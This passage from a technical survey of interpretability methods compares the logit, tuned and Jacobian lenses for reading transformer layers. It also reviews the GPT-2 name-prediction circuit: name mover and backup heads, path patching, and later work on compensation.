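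This is good evidence that the two kinds of information appear at different points, but weaker evidence that the early signal drives the answer. Wong and colleagues also took the part of the stream that the probe read in one prompt and copied it into another. Copying it at the line break had almost no effect on the output, and the intervention became effective only at the opening bracket immediately before the answer. A probe can detect information that the rest of the model does not use in that form.

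*The Hard Decision Layer* also reports results that point towards translation, from a test that replaced the letter labels in QASC questions with roman numerals. With roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.57 after the jump at layer 25 to 0.77 at the output. With letters, it rose from 0.70 to 0.72. The questions were the same and the final accuracy was no worse, so the extra gain in the later layers probably had to do with the labels. Llama showed almost no such contrast, gaining 0.17 after the jump with roman numerals and 0.15 with letters.

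The study includes no patching or muting, so its results don't show whether the jump marks the choice of an option or the appearance of a letter for an option already chosen. The work on other models makes the second reading at least as plausible. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines "commitment" differently, as the point in the text, before the answer appears, from which the favoured answer no longer changes.

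### What later layers do after a rank has settled

If a token has settled in first place under the plain lens, stopping the model at that layer would by definition give the same top token as running every layer. But nobody can identify the settling layer without running the remaining layers, so anyone who wants to save computation has to guess from the layers already run.

Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, tried one such rule on Qwen3 0.6B, a model with 28 layers. The rule treated a token as settled once the rank of the correct next word had stayed the same for five consecutive layers. Predictions made at that point agreed with the full model 95.7 per cent of the time, but the rule skipped only 5.1 per cent of the layers, so this agreement is weak evidence that the later layers hardly matter. Words whose rank never held steady for five layers counted as settling at the last one, where agreement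 is automatic. For proper nouns, the rule skipped no layers and agreement was 100 per cent. For conjunctions, it skipped 21 per cent of the layers, and the early prediction differed from the full model's about 15 per cent of the time.

*The Hard Decision Layer* suggests that removing up to 43.75 per cent of Llama's layers, everything after layer 18, would keep accuracy competitive. Its own results count against this, because Llama gains between 14 and 17 percentage points after the jump on three of the four datasets. Only Qwen's results support stopping at the jump, and those with roman-numeral labels show that even this support depends on the choice of labels. The paper does warn that pruning could do substantial damage when the prompt format changes.

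Later layers can still affect the output after a token's rank has stopped changing. Suppose "Paris" takes first place with a logit 0.1 above that of "the", which makes it 1.1 times as likely. If the remaining layers keep "Paris" first but widen the gap to 3, it becomes 20 times as likely, and text sampled from these probabilities will be quite different. Wiegreffe and colleagues observed something close to this in Olmo. When the prompt included three worked examples, the last three layers raised the chosen letter far above every other token in the vocabulary. Without the examples, those layers did not, though the model chose among the four letters with similar accuracy.

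Later layers also compute information used at other positions. The residual stream at "is" keeps changing after the prediction "Paris" has settled, and heads at the following words read those later states. Rathi points out that his test leaves this out, since it only checks whether a token's own prediction stays the same when computation stops early, not how the frozen state would affect later words.

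Late layers can still change token scores while the ranking stays steady. One head may raise a competing token's score while another lowers it, and the ranking shows only the net result. That net result can also change very late. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracked the probability of a word that the prompt had told a 28-layer model not to use. Up to layer 21, the probability was close to zero whether or not the model went on to use the word. It then rose in both cases until around layer 25, after which it fell when the model avoided the word and kept rising when the model used it.

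## How the choice of lens changes the reading

In the early layers, Gupta and colleagues' tuned lens ranked common words highest, while the plain logit lens ranked rare ones highest. Both decoded the same residual stream, but each lens replaces the layers it skips with something different.

### Coordinates that drift between layers

The unembedding matrix is trained to decode the residual stream after the last layer. If it is applied after layer 10, it gives a sensible score for "Paris" only if the stream already represents "Paris" along the same direction as after the last layer. For example, if we ignore normalisation, the stream might have just two coordinates, with (1, 0) as the unembedding column for "Paris". A middle layer stores "Paris" as (0, 3), and later layers copy it from the second coordinate into the first. After the middle layer, the logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 0, even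 though the stream already encodes it.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found drift of this kind in Pythia 12B. For each layer they computed a covariance matrix, which records how the stream's coordinates vary together across many texts. Matrices from layers farther apart were less alike, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it. Two coordinates with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison, but the drift remains without them.

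The same paper points out that the logit lens in effect sets everything the later layers add to the residual stream to zero, so it has the same weakness as zero ablation. If those additions are far from zero on average, the unembedding receives a vector unlike those in training.

How much this matters depends on the model. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, another older open model, it gave no interpretable predictions for a sample passage before layer 21, even in a version that kept the last layer in place. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the word the model had just read. So nostalgebraist's argument that residual connections keep all layers in the same coordinates holds better for some models than for others.

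### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' correction is to fit a translation for each layer:

$$z_w^{(l)} = \mathrm{LN}(A_l x^{l} + b_l)\cdot u_w$$

$A_l$ is a square matrix that can rotate and stretch the stream, and $b_l$ is a constant vector that stands in for the average of the missing writes. Together they form an affine map, which the paper calls a translator. Training starts from a translator that changes nothing and adjusts it to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. This divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Each translator was trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, about 65 million tokens in all. The text came from held-out portions of the models' own training data where available, and from the Pile, a large public text collection, for GPT-2 and BLOOM.

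The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and it was less biased towards particular words. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each word's probability over many texts and compared the averages with those at the output. The logit lens on GPT-Neo 2.7B was off by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. Translators fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B also worked on nearby layers. They did worse where the layers' covariances had drifted further apart (a correlation of −0.78), which supports drift as the explanation.

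However, a translator trained this way may use anything in the stream that happens to predict the output. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing the directions that most affected the lens, and found that this also tended to affect the model's output disproportionately. So the lens uses features that matter to the model, but it may still read them as the wrong word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a question it could answer with "red" only by first working out "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the layers onwards. "Mars" appeared lower in the list at some layers but never reached the top.

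Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of the model, the matrix $A_l$ left the stream almost unchanged. In those layers, the tuned lens without the constant $b_l$ gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens. The constant is the same for every prompt, so the tuned lens's better predictions in those layers came from favouring words that are likely in general. This may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues found common words leading in early layers, although nobody has shown that their lenses for Pythia and Llama behave the same way.

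### The Jacobian lens

The same Anthropic paper, from July 2026, introduced a lens that is not trained to predict anything. It relies on derivatives. Nudge one coordinate of the stream at layer $l$, and every coordinate of the final stream moves by some amount, both at that position and at later ones. The table of these responses is a Jacobian matrix. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues took an average:

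$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and $L$ is the final layer. The prompts were 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. The lens then reads a state with

$$z_w^{(l)} = \mathrm{LN}(J_l x^{l})\cdot u_w$$

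If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this becomes the logit lens. (For Sonnet 4.5 the derivatives actually stop at the second-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the later layers copy 0.8 of the second coordinate into the first and otherwise leave the stream alone. Then

$$J_l = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

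and the state (0, 3) becomes (2.4, 3), so "Paris" scores 2.4 where the logit lens gave 0. If the later layers make this copy in only half of all contexts, the average entry falls to 0.4 and the score to 1.2. It would be 1.2 even on a prompt where the copying happens in full. The averaging is deliberate, because Gurnee and colleagues wanted the model's general disposition to use a word and not the use it makes of the word in one prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries a compromise: it sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately within each.

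### What would come next and what might come later

The lenses answer different questions, so a disagreement between them need not mean that one is wrong.

| Lens | What replaces the remaining layers | Fitted on | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Nothing | What would the model predict here if it stopped at this layer? |
| Tuned lens | An affine map trained to match the output | About 65 million tokens | What is the best guess at the model's final prediction here? |
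| Jacobian lens | The later layers' average first-order effect | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens | Which words does this state tend to make more likely, here or later? |

In "The capital of France is", the word after "France" is "is", so a lens that measures only next-word prediction is unlikely to rank "Paris" highly at the "France" position. "Paris" is more likely to rank highly there under a lens that also counts effects on later words.

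Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the two readings on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. Their prompts included "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the 25 American cities that the model handled correctly, the state was among the Jacobian lens's top five words at the city's position from a median of layer 7, but it was among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. A wrong state never entered either lens's top five. The gap was much smaller for final answers on questions that the model went on to answer step by step. In readings taken before the reasoning began, the Jacobian lens showed the answer only one or two layers earlier than the logit lens.

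They also changed the stream along each lens's direction for a word. To make the model answer "Tokyo" after a question about France, one can push the last position towards "Tokyo", or replace "France" with "Japan" where the country is named. Pushing the last position towards the new answer worked on at least 90 per cent of items from layer 7 with the logit lens's direction, but only from layer 28 with the Jacobian lens's. Replacing the country at layer 20 worked on 73 per cent of pairs with the Jacobian lens's direction and 2 per cent with the logit lens's. These results fit the difference between the two questions. They also count against the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which describes the logit lens as mainly a decoding tool with little use for interventions.

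Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens misses some words. In tasks that asked for a word's antonym or French translation, the lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own position at layer 4. Replacing the word along the lens's direction almost never worked, although copying in the whole state from another prompt succeeded on 80 to 88 per cent of pairs. Results were worst for words with many dictionary senses. A plausible reason is that the lens averages over contexts, which keeps the effects a word has in every context and loses those it has in only some. The effects of a word such as "flat" vary with context, unlike those of country names.

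A word may also be readable without affecting the answer. "Texas" was also readable at the last position, from layer 23, but replacing it there with another state produced the new state's capital in at most 8 per cent of American pairs, compared with 92 per cent at the city's position.

Gurnee and colleagues' comparison shows the same trade-off on Sonnet 4.5. They assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found these hidden words more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets. Its margin over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on four. But it agreed least with the model's next-token predictions, falling behind even the logit lens at most layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, because the lens was never meant to anticipate the output. That is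 reasonable, but it makes the Jacobian lens a poor choice for following the rank of the next word across layers, which is how most of the studies of settling layers use a lens.

### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

A self-described beginner has published a test of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and medium (124 and 355 million parameters). The first measure was the median rank, over 60 prompts, that each lens gave at each earlier layer to the word the model ranked first at its output. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens kept this rank between 1 and 43. The Jacobian lens put the word in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, and did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. In GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23. The post says the Jacobian lens did better at layer 0, but the ranks it reports there are 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens,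 which would make the Jacobian lens slightly worse.

The second measure covered the words one to five places further on, which should have favoured the Jacobian lens. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse by 8 to 9 nats (natural-log units) at every distance. A gap of 8 nats means roughly 3,000 times less probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew with distance, from 5.0 nats at the nearest word to 7.3 at the furthest. These gaps are smaller than those in GPT-2 small at every distance, although the post concludes that the gap widens in larger models.

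The implementation passed two checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J_l$, and its derivatives matched the measured effects of perturbing the network. The author used AI to write the code and first fitted the lens to 30 sequences, far fewer than Anthropic's 1,000. Refitting it on 150 changed little. The number of sequences is probably not the main problem, because Gurnee and colleagues' lens beat the other two at finding hidden words with only ten prompts.

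The choice of positions mattered more. The first few positions of a text often carry extreme values, which can distort an average. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence cut the Jacobian lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 cut it to 408. The lens still did worse at every layer, but a twentyfold improvement from changing one setting suggests that the fit was far from optimal.

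The result on the first measure is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' figures, in which their lens also did worst at predicting the next word. The result for later words is harder to explain away, because the lens averages over effects on later positions. But the words that follow in ordinary text are a noisy test of what a state makes the model more likely to output. The experiment also didn't try to recover hidden intermediate words, which is the lens's purpose, and GPT-2 is a favourable case for the logit lens.

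*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a separate engineering analysis of GPT-2 medium, found the same weakness at predicting the next word and suggested a cause. A few directions in the fitted Jacobian were about ten times stronger than the path that carries the stream forward, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, to give $J_l + \lambda I$, improved the lens at every layer. Much of that improvement is unsurprising, because a large $\lambda$ turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture also beat the logit lens alone, scoring 0.294 against 0.275. This is a small gain on one model and one measure, and some of the analysis used only 32 samples.

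### Tests on other model families

Evidence from newer models is more favourable, although most of it concerns steering or hidden words rather than next-token ranks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) steered 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, by adding the Jacobian lens's direction for a chosen word about halfway through the layers. In 18 of the models, at least 92 per cent of the 300 words tried then ranked first among 1,500 candidates. In Qwen3 8B, the figure was 52 per cent at that depth and 98.7 per cent at a later layer.

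The number of positions pushed may explain why these results seem to contradict the late success of such pushes in Gemma 3 4B. The 19-model study pushed every position from the sixteenth onwards, whereas Zahedi and colleagues pushed only the last one. If the Jacobian direction works mainly by changing the information later positions receive through attention, pushing many positions should help.

*R-Lens* tested whether the lens's readings are noisy in early layers because those layers hold no readable content or because the lens fits them poorly. It kept the averaging but changed how the derivatives are calculated, for example by holding the divisor in each normalisation constant, as the head projection does with the final spread. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the altered lens ranked "Japan" highly at "sushi" from layer 2, while the original did so only from layer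 14. The published lenses include ones for Qwen and Gemma models with 27 to 122 billion parameters. The altered lens found hidden words more often in every model tested except the smallest in each of the two architectures, and its advantage grew with model size. In nearly every case, removing its directions also reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the original's did. So at least some of the blank or garbled readings in early layers come from the way the lens was fitted.

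Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, hosts fitted Jacobian lenses for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, so repeating the GPT-2 comparison on newer models would be fairly easy. The results could still mislead for Gemma 4. According to *An Exploration of the J-Lens*, its final normalisation shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others, so a state may move the final stream a long way yet barely change any word's score.

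### Common words and flattering ranks

The GPT-2 test also exposed a problem with ranks that affects both lenses. Both lenses include a constant $b_w$ in each token's logit. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, $b_w$ had a correlation of 0.656 with the log of the token's frequency. Both lists therefore favour common words before the stream contributes anything. The next word in a text is often a common one, so it tends to start with a good rank.

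Subtracting $b_w$ at layer 0 of GPT-2 small worsened the right word's median rank from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still ranked the right word better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers. A random ordering of the vocabulary would give a median rank of about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens's result at layer 0 is worse than chance, while the logit lens's is far better. The state at layer 0 therefore does carry information about the next word, though much less than a rank of 43 suggests.

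A related trial shows that ranks can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the Jacobian's entries made the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries belonged to two coordinates known for extreme values in GPT-2. Counting how many different tokens a lens ranks first would expose this kind of false success.

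Whether to subtract $b_w$ depends on the question. It is part of the model's output, so an estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer should include it. A study of what the layers up to that point have computed should leave it out, as the head projection already does, because it carries no information about that computation.

### Translating a single head's write

If the stream's coordinates drift, the plain head projection may misread heads in early and middle layers for the same reason the logit lens misreads the stream. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) proposed a correction called HeadLens in *Counting Circuits*, a study of how Qwen2.5-VL 7B counts objects in a picture. The model accepts images as well as text and has 784 heads, 28 in each of its 28 layers.

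For each layer they fitted one translator, a matrix $W_l$ and a constant $b_l$, to the combined output of all the layer's heads. As with the tuned lens, the aim was to match the model's final probabilities. They then applied the same translator to each head's write $a_h$ separately:

$$z_w^{h} = \mathrm{LN}(W_l\, a_h + b_l)\cdot u_w$$

The paper's main text omits the normalisation, but the appendix on fitting includes it. The paper's comparison used 2,000 synthetic images of coloured polygons, 200 for each count from one to ten. For a given attention head output, HeadLens estimates which final answer tends to accompany similar outputs.

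The translator might supply the answer itself. Che and colleagues raise this concern about an older method, AttentionLens, which trains a separate map for each head. Those maps bypass the matrix that turns a head's internal result into what it writes, so they can pick up information that the head holds but never passes on. On the same images, the top word from AttentionLens matched the model's answer 40.5 per cent of the time on average across all 784 heads, even though patching had identified only 43 heads as important for counting. For HeadLens the average was 15.7 per cent, with a few heads in layer 26 standing out. Both methods picked out the same three heads in that layer, which were also the three most important in the patching test.

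Che and colleagues conclude that HeadLens measures "causal contribution" while AttentionLens measures "information existence", but "causal contribution" is too strong because the HeadLens translator learns from correlations with the final answer. If part of what a head writes reliably accompanies the answer "three", the translator can turn it into "three" whether or not any later layer uses it. HeadLens does have the advantage of starting from what the head writes and using a translator that isn't fitted to any single head, but the evidence that these heads affect the count comes from the patching.

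The constant $b_l$ also makes HeadLens produce a full list of words for a head that writes nothing, whereas under the plain projection such a head contributes zero to every word. The list comes from $b_l$ alone, and when the translators are fitted to questions whose answers are all numbers, it may well contain numbers. The normalisation makes this problem harder to notice because it scales weak and strong results to a similar size.

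Number words in a head's list are therefore weak evidence that the head counts. A list that changes with the picture is stronger evidence. One head in layer 26 had the correct count as its top word 77 per cent of the time, whereas a fixed top word would be correct only 10 per cent of the time, because the ten counts were equally common. Five of the twenty most important heads had the correct number among their top ten words exactly 10 per cent of the time, as would happen if each list always contained the same single number. These heads may still contribute to the count by passing information to later heads in a way that their word lists don't show.

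Decoding a zero vector with each layer's translator would show which words come from its constant term. Comparing the remaining words with the same head's plain projection would show how much the translation adds.

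## Name prediction in GPT-2: reading heads and muting them

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) combined head projections with muting and patching on one narrow task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Much of the later argument about reading and muting heads goes back to its results. The model is old and tiny by current standards, so the study is a better guide to the methods than to how current models work.

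### The prompts and the score

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". A simple rule produces this answer by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random first names from a list of 100, along with common places and objects. The two names appeared in either order in the opening clause.

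The score was the logit difference, in this example the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent, so most of the rest must have gone to words other than the two names.

GPT-2 small does not predict names well on every version of the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that the model preferred the right name only 57 per cent of the time and ranked it first in 13 per cent of cases. Other recent studies of the same model found clear margins for the right name, so the prompts or the scoring probably explain the difference.

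To mute a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over prompts built from the same template but with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Ordinary task prompts all repeat a name, so an average over them would still have carried the information that some name had occurred twice.

### Heads that write toward a name, or against it

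The first search covered every head at the last word, "to". The researchers replaced each head's output with its output from a matching three-name prompt, held all the other heads at their original outputs and measured the change in the logit difference. This change is close to the difference between the two outputs' head projections, but not identical, because the effects of the feed-forward blocks and the final normalisation could still change.

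Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Swapping the writes of heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from 0), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Swapping the writes of heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally lower the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John".

The three promoting heads gave "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention on average. Across 500 prompts, the more they attended to either name, the larger the dot product between their output and that name's unembedding column (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. The researchers left the final normalisation out of the dot products because approximating it was complicated and gave similar results.

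A correlation on the task's own prompts could have some other cause, so Wang and colleagues also tested the OV circuit by itself. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first feed-forward block, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 trials in which the same name ranked among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95 per cent, while the average head scored below 20 per cent. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower those names' logits. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices, the name reached the top five in 98 per cent of trials, compared with 12 per cent for the average head. They speculated that the negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes.

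Like Dar and colleagues' weight tables, the copy test measures what a head tends to write, which can differ from what it writes on a real prompt. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified all five heads the same way from their weights alone, but found that each also implements many other relations between words. In GPT-2 medium, it found 31 name-copying heads besides the known name movers, so the ability to copy names may not be enough to identify the heads that supply the answer.

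### How path patching found the heads that steer attention

A head that copies names would write "John" as readily as "Mary", so the right answer depends on where the name movers attend. Where they attend depends on their queries, the vectors they compute at "to" and compare with every earlier position. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for earlier heads whose outputs feed into those queries.

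Muting an earlier head would change everything downstream at once, so they isolated this route with path patching. With head 8.6 as the sender and the query of 9.9 as the destination, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a matching three-name prompt, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its original output, except 8.6, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. The feed-forward blocks recompute as usual.
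3. Record the query that 9.9 would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only that query with the recorded one and letting everything after it respond.

The drop in logit difference during the last run measures how much head 8.6 contributes through that one query. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They found the name movers with the same procedure, using the final logits as the destination.

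Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. At "to", they put an average of 51 per cent of their attention on the second "John". When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The paper calls these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John", but we call them steering heads.

None of the four was among the heads with a large direct effect on the logits, so a search by projection alone would have passed over them. The prediction nevertheless depends on them. The study's final account of the task, its circuit, contains 26 heads. An appendix gives this circuit a logit difference of 2.62 when every other head is muted, and only 0.24 when the four steering heads are muted too. (The main text puts the circuit at about 3.10 and does not explain the gap.)

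The steering heads turned out to send two kinds of information: which name is repeated, and where its first occurrence stands. To separate them, Wang and colleagues altered the prompts and copied only the steering heads' outputs back into the original run. Swapping the order of the names in the first clause reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name as "John". Other changes replace the names at random or make "Mary" the repeated one. The logit differences were:

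| Name signal | Position signal kept | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model favours "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The two effects roughly add: position contributes about 2.31 logits in either direction and the name about 0.99. No vocabulary word expresses a position in the sentence, so a projection would be a poor way to look for the larger signal, even in a head with a large write. The position seems to be relative, since outputs copied from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns" left the score unchanged at 3.57.

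Path patching also traced the position signal further back, to heads that work at the second "John". Two of them, the duplicate-detecting heads, attend to the first "John". Two others are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. The induction heads rely on other heads that copy information from each token to the next. Patching the duplicate-detecting and induction heads with a reversed position signal produced at least 88 per cent of the drop produced by patching the steering heads. Changing the names while keeping their positions produced less than 8 per cent. All these heads write at positions before "to", so a projection onto the next-word logits at "to" cannot include them.

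### What happened when the name movers were muted

Wang and colleagues then muted all three name movers together. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

The researchers repeated the search for direct effects in the muted model to find out what had replaced the name movers. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers had a weaker effect against the right name, and one of them, head 10.7, now had a slight effect in its favour. The researchers picked eight of the heads that now had a direct effect above 2 per cent and belonged to no other group, and called them backup name movers. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary.

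Four of the eight heads behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and write both names, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have changed what they write in response to the muting, because no name mover is in an earlier layer. They are on the list because their direct effect passed the threshold after the muting, which could happen without any compensation.

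### What projection, attention and muting each contributed

The direct-effect test, supported by projection and the copy score, showed which heads write toward a name in the last step, which write against it, and what rule they follow. It could not explain why the model picks "Mary", because a head that copies whatever it attends to would copy "John" equally well.

The attention pattern filled part of that gap by showing that the name movers attend mostly to "Mary". On its own, the pattern would have been misleading, because the negative name movers attend to "Mary" too and differ from the name movers only in what they write.

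The drop of 5 per cent after muting the three name movers is misleading. It would normally suggest that these heads are unimportant, but the direct-effect test had ranked them at the top. Both results are correct, because the name movers supply much of the answer in the intact model, yet the model can largely do without them. The researchers found the backup heads only when they muted the name movers and then measured direct effects again.

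Almost all the evidence for the claim about the steering heads comes from patching. The attention patterns showed that these heads attend to the second "John", but not how the model uses that information.

### How complete the account is

With every other head muted, the 26 heads keep 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model. Matching the model's score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete, because the effects of leaving out heads that help and heads that hurt can cancel out.

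In a harder test, Wang and colleagues also muted the same subset of heads in the circuit and in the full model and compared the results. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave similar scores in both. But when they searched for the subsets where the two differed most, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, nearly the whole effect. These subsets mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

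The study also doesn't explain most of what the feed-forward blocks do. Muting the first block reversed the preference between the names, and muting all the later blocks together brought the logit difference to −1.1.

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors, and it did. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the clauses cut the average logit difference to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23 per cent of the time. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, the difference was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

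### Later work on the backup heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the muting experiment on their own prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11 per cent, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise offset the removal, they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backup heads partly compensate for the missing name movers. This further drop is about half the rise in the backup heads' contribution, perhaps because other components adjusted in turn.

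They also tested whether the backup heads could be found without first removing the name movers. They scored each method by how often it ranks a backup head above a non-backup head, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Muting heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.60. Measuring how much the effect of muting each head grows after the name movers are removed scored 0.94. Comparing each head's direct contribution to the names before and after the removal scored 0.97, but Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads in a similar way. Removing other trios of heads that did similar damage exposed the backups no better than chance, so the response is specific to the name movers.

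The word "backup" suggests heads that lie idle until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue against this. They did not mute 9.6 and 9.9 outright but weakened their name signal in steps, from full strength ($\lambda = 1$) through no signal ($\lambda = 0$) to the signal for the other name ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much each later head $r$ contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

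$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 followed a straight line with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Their contribution grows steadily as the name movers' signal weakens, starting from the intact model, whereas a head that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump. This suggests that the seven heads are already restrained in the intact model and that muting lifts the restraint.

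The steepest slope, −0.886, was that of head 10.7, which is a negative head rather than a backup head. The next steepest was −0.127. Head 10.7 accounts for about 70 per cent of the seven heads' combined slope, and it suppresses less when there is less to suppress. Gong and colleagues' figures suggest a larger role for the backup heads, but they removed all three name movers and counted direct contributions, while Ahmad and colleagues changed two and measured total effects.

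The evidence for a straight line is good but narrow. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three strengths and tested it on two others in between, so a gentle curve might have fit as well. When they left the intact model out of the fit, two of the seven heads no longer qualified, and a head in layer 8 qualified even though the intervention cannot reach it. Head 11.10's response was curved until they also controlled head 10.7, which made it nearly straight.

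On their scale, muting a head with an average is also not fully uniform across prompts. The average was close to zero signal for both heads over all the prompts. But it fell outside the range between the head's two normal values on 40 per cent of prompt pairs for 9.6 and 8 per cent for 9.9.

The compensation seems to work through attention. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the name movers' outputs make backup heads attend less to the right name and negative heads attend more. Muting the name movers reverses both effects, so the backup heads copy "Mary" more and the negative heads suppress it less. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' weight analysis, in which a later head's slope tended to be steeper the better the name movers' outputs aligned with its query weights. Alignment with its key or value weights made no difference.

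McDougall and colleagues then tested which part of the name movers' output affects the backup heads. They removed the component along the right name's unembedding column from the input to the backup heads' queries, and most backup heads hardly changed. So even for the name movers, which projection describes best, the part of the output that controls most backup heads doesn't contribute to the right name's score.

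### A warning about the comparison prompt

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two directions of patching give different estimates of how important the heads in this circuit are. Corrupting a single head in an intact run underestimates the importance of the backup heads, while restoring a single head in a corrupted run shows almost no effect for the heads that detect the repetition.

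How much the two methods disagree depends on the comparison prompt. When that prompt swaps the two names, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads have a correlation of 0.92. When it uses three random names, as Wang and colleagues did, the correlation is 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Any report that ranks heads by patching score on this task should therefore state the direction of the patch and the comparison prompt.

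In the same paper, patching all 144 heads with their three-name outputs lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by roughly 4.7. Once those 26 are patched, also patching the other 118 raises the difference by about one logit. Those 118 heads were pushing toward the wrong name, which is hard to reconcile with the view that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant.

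### The steering route in the weights and in other models

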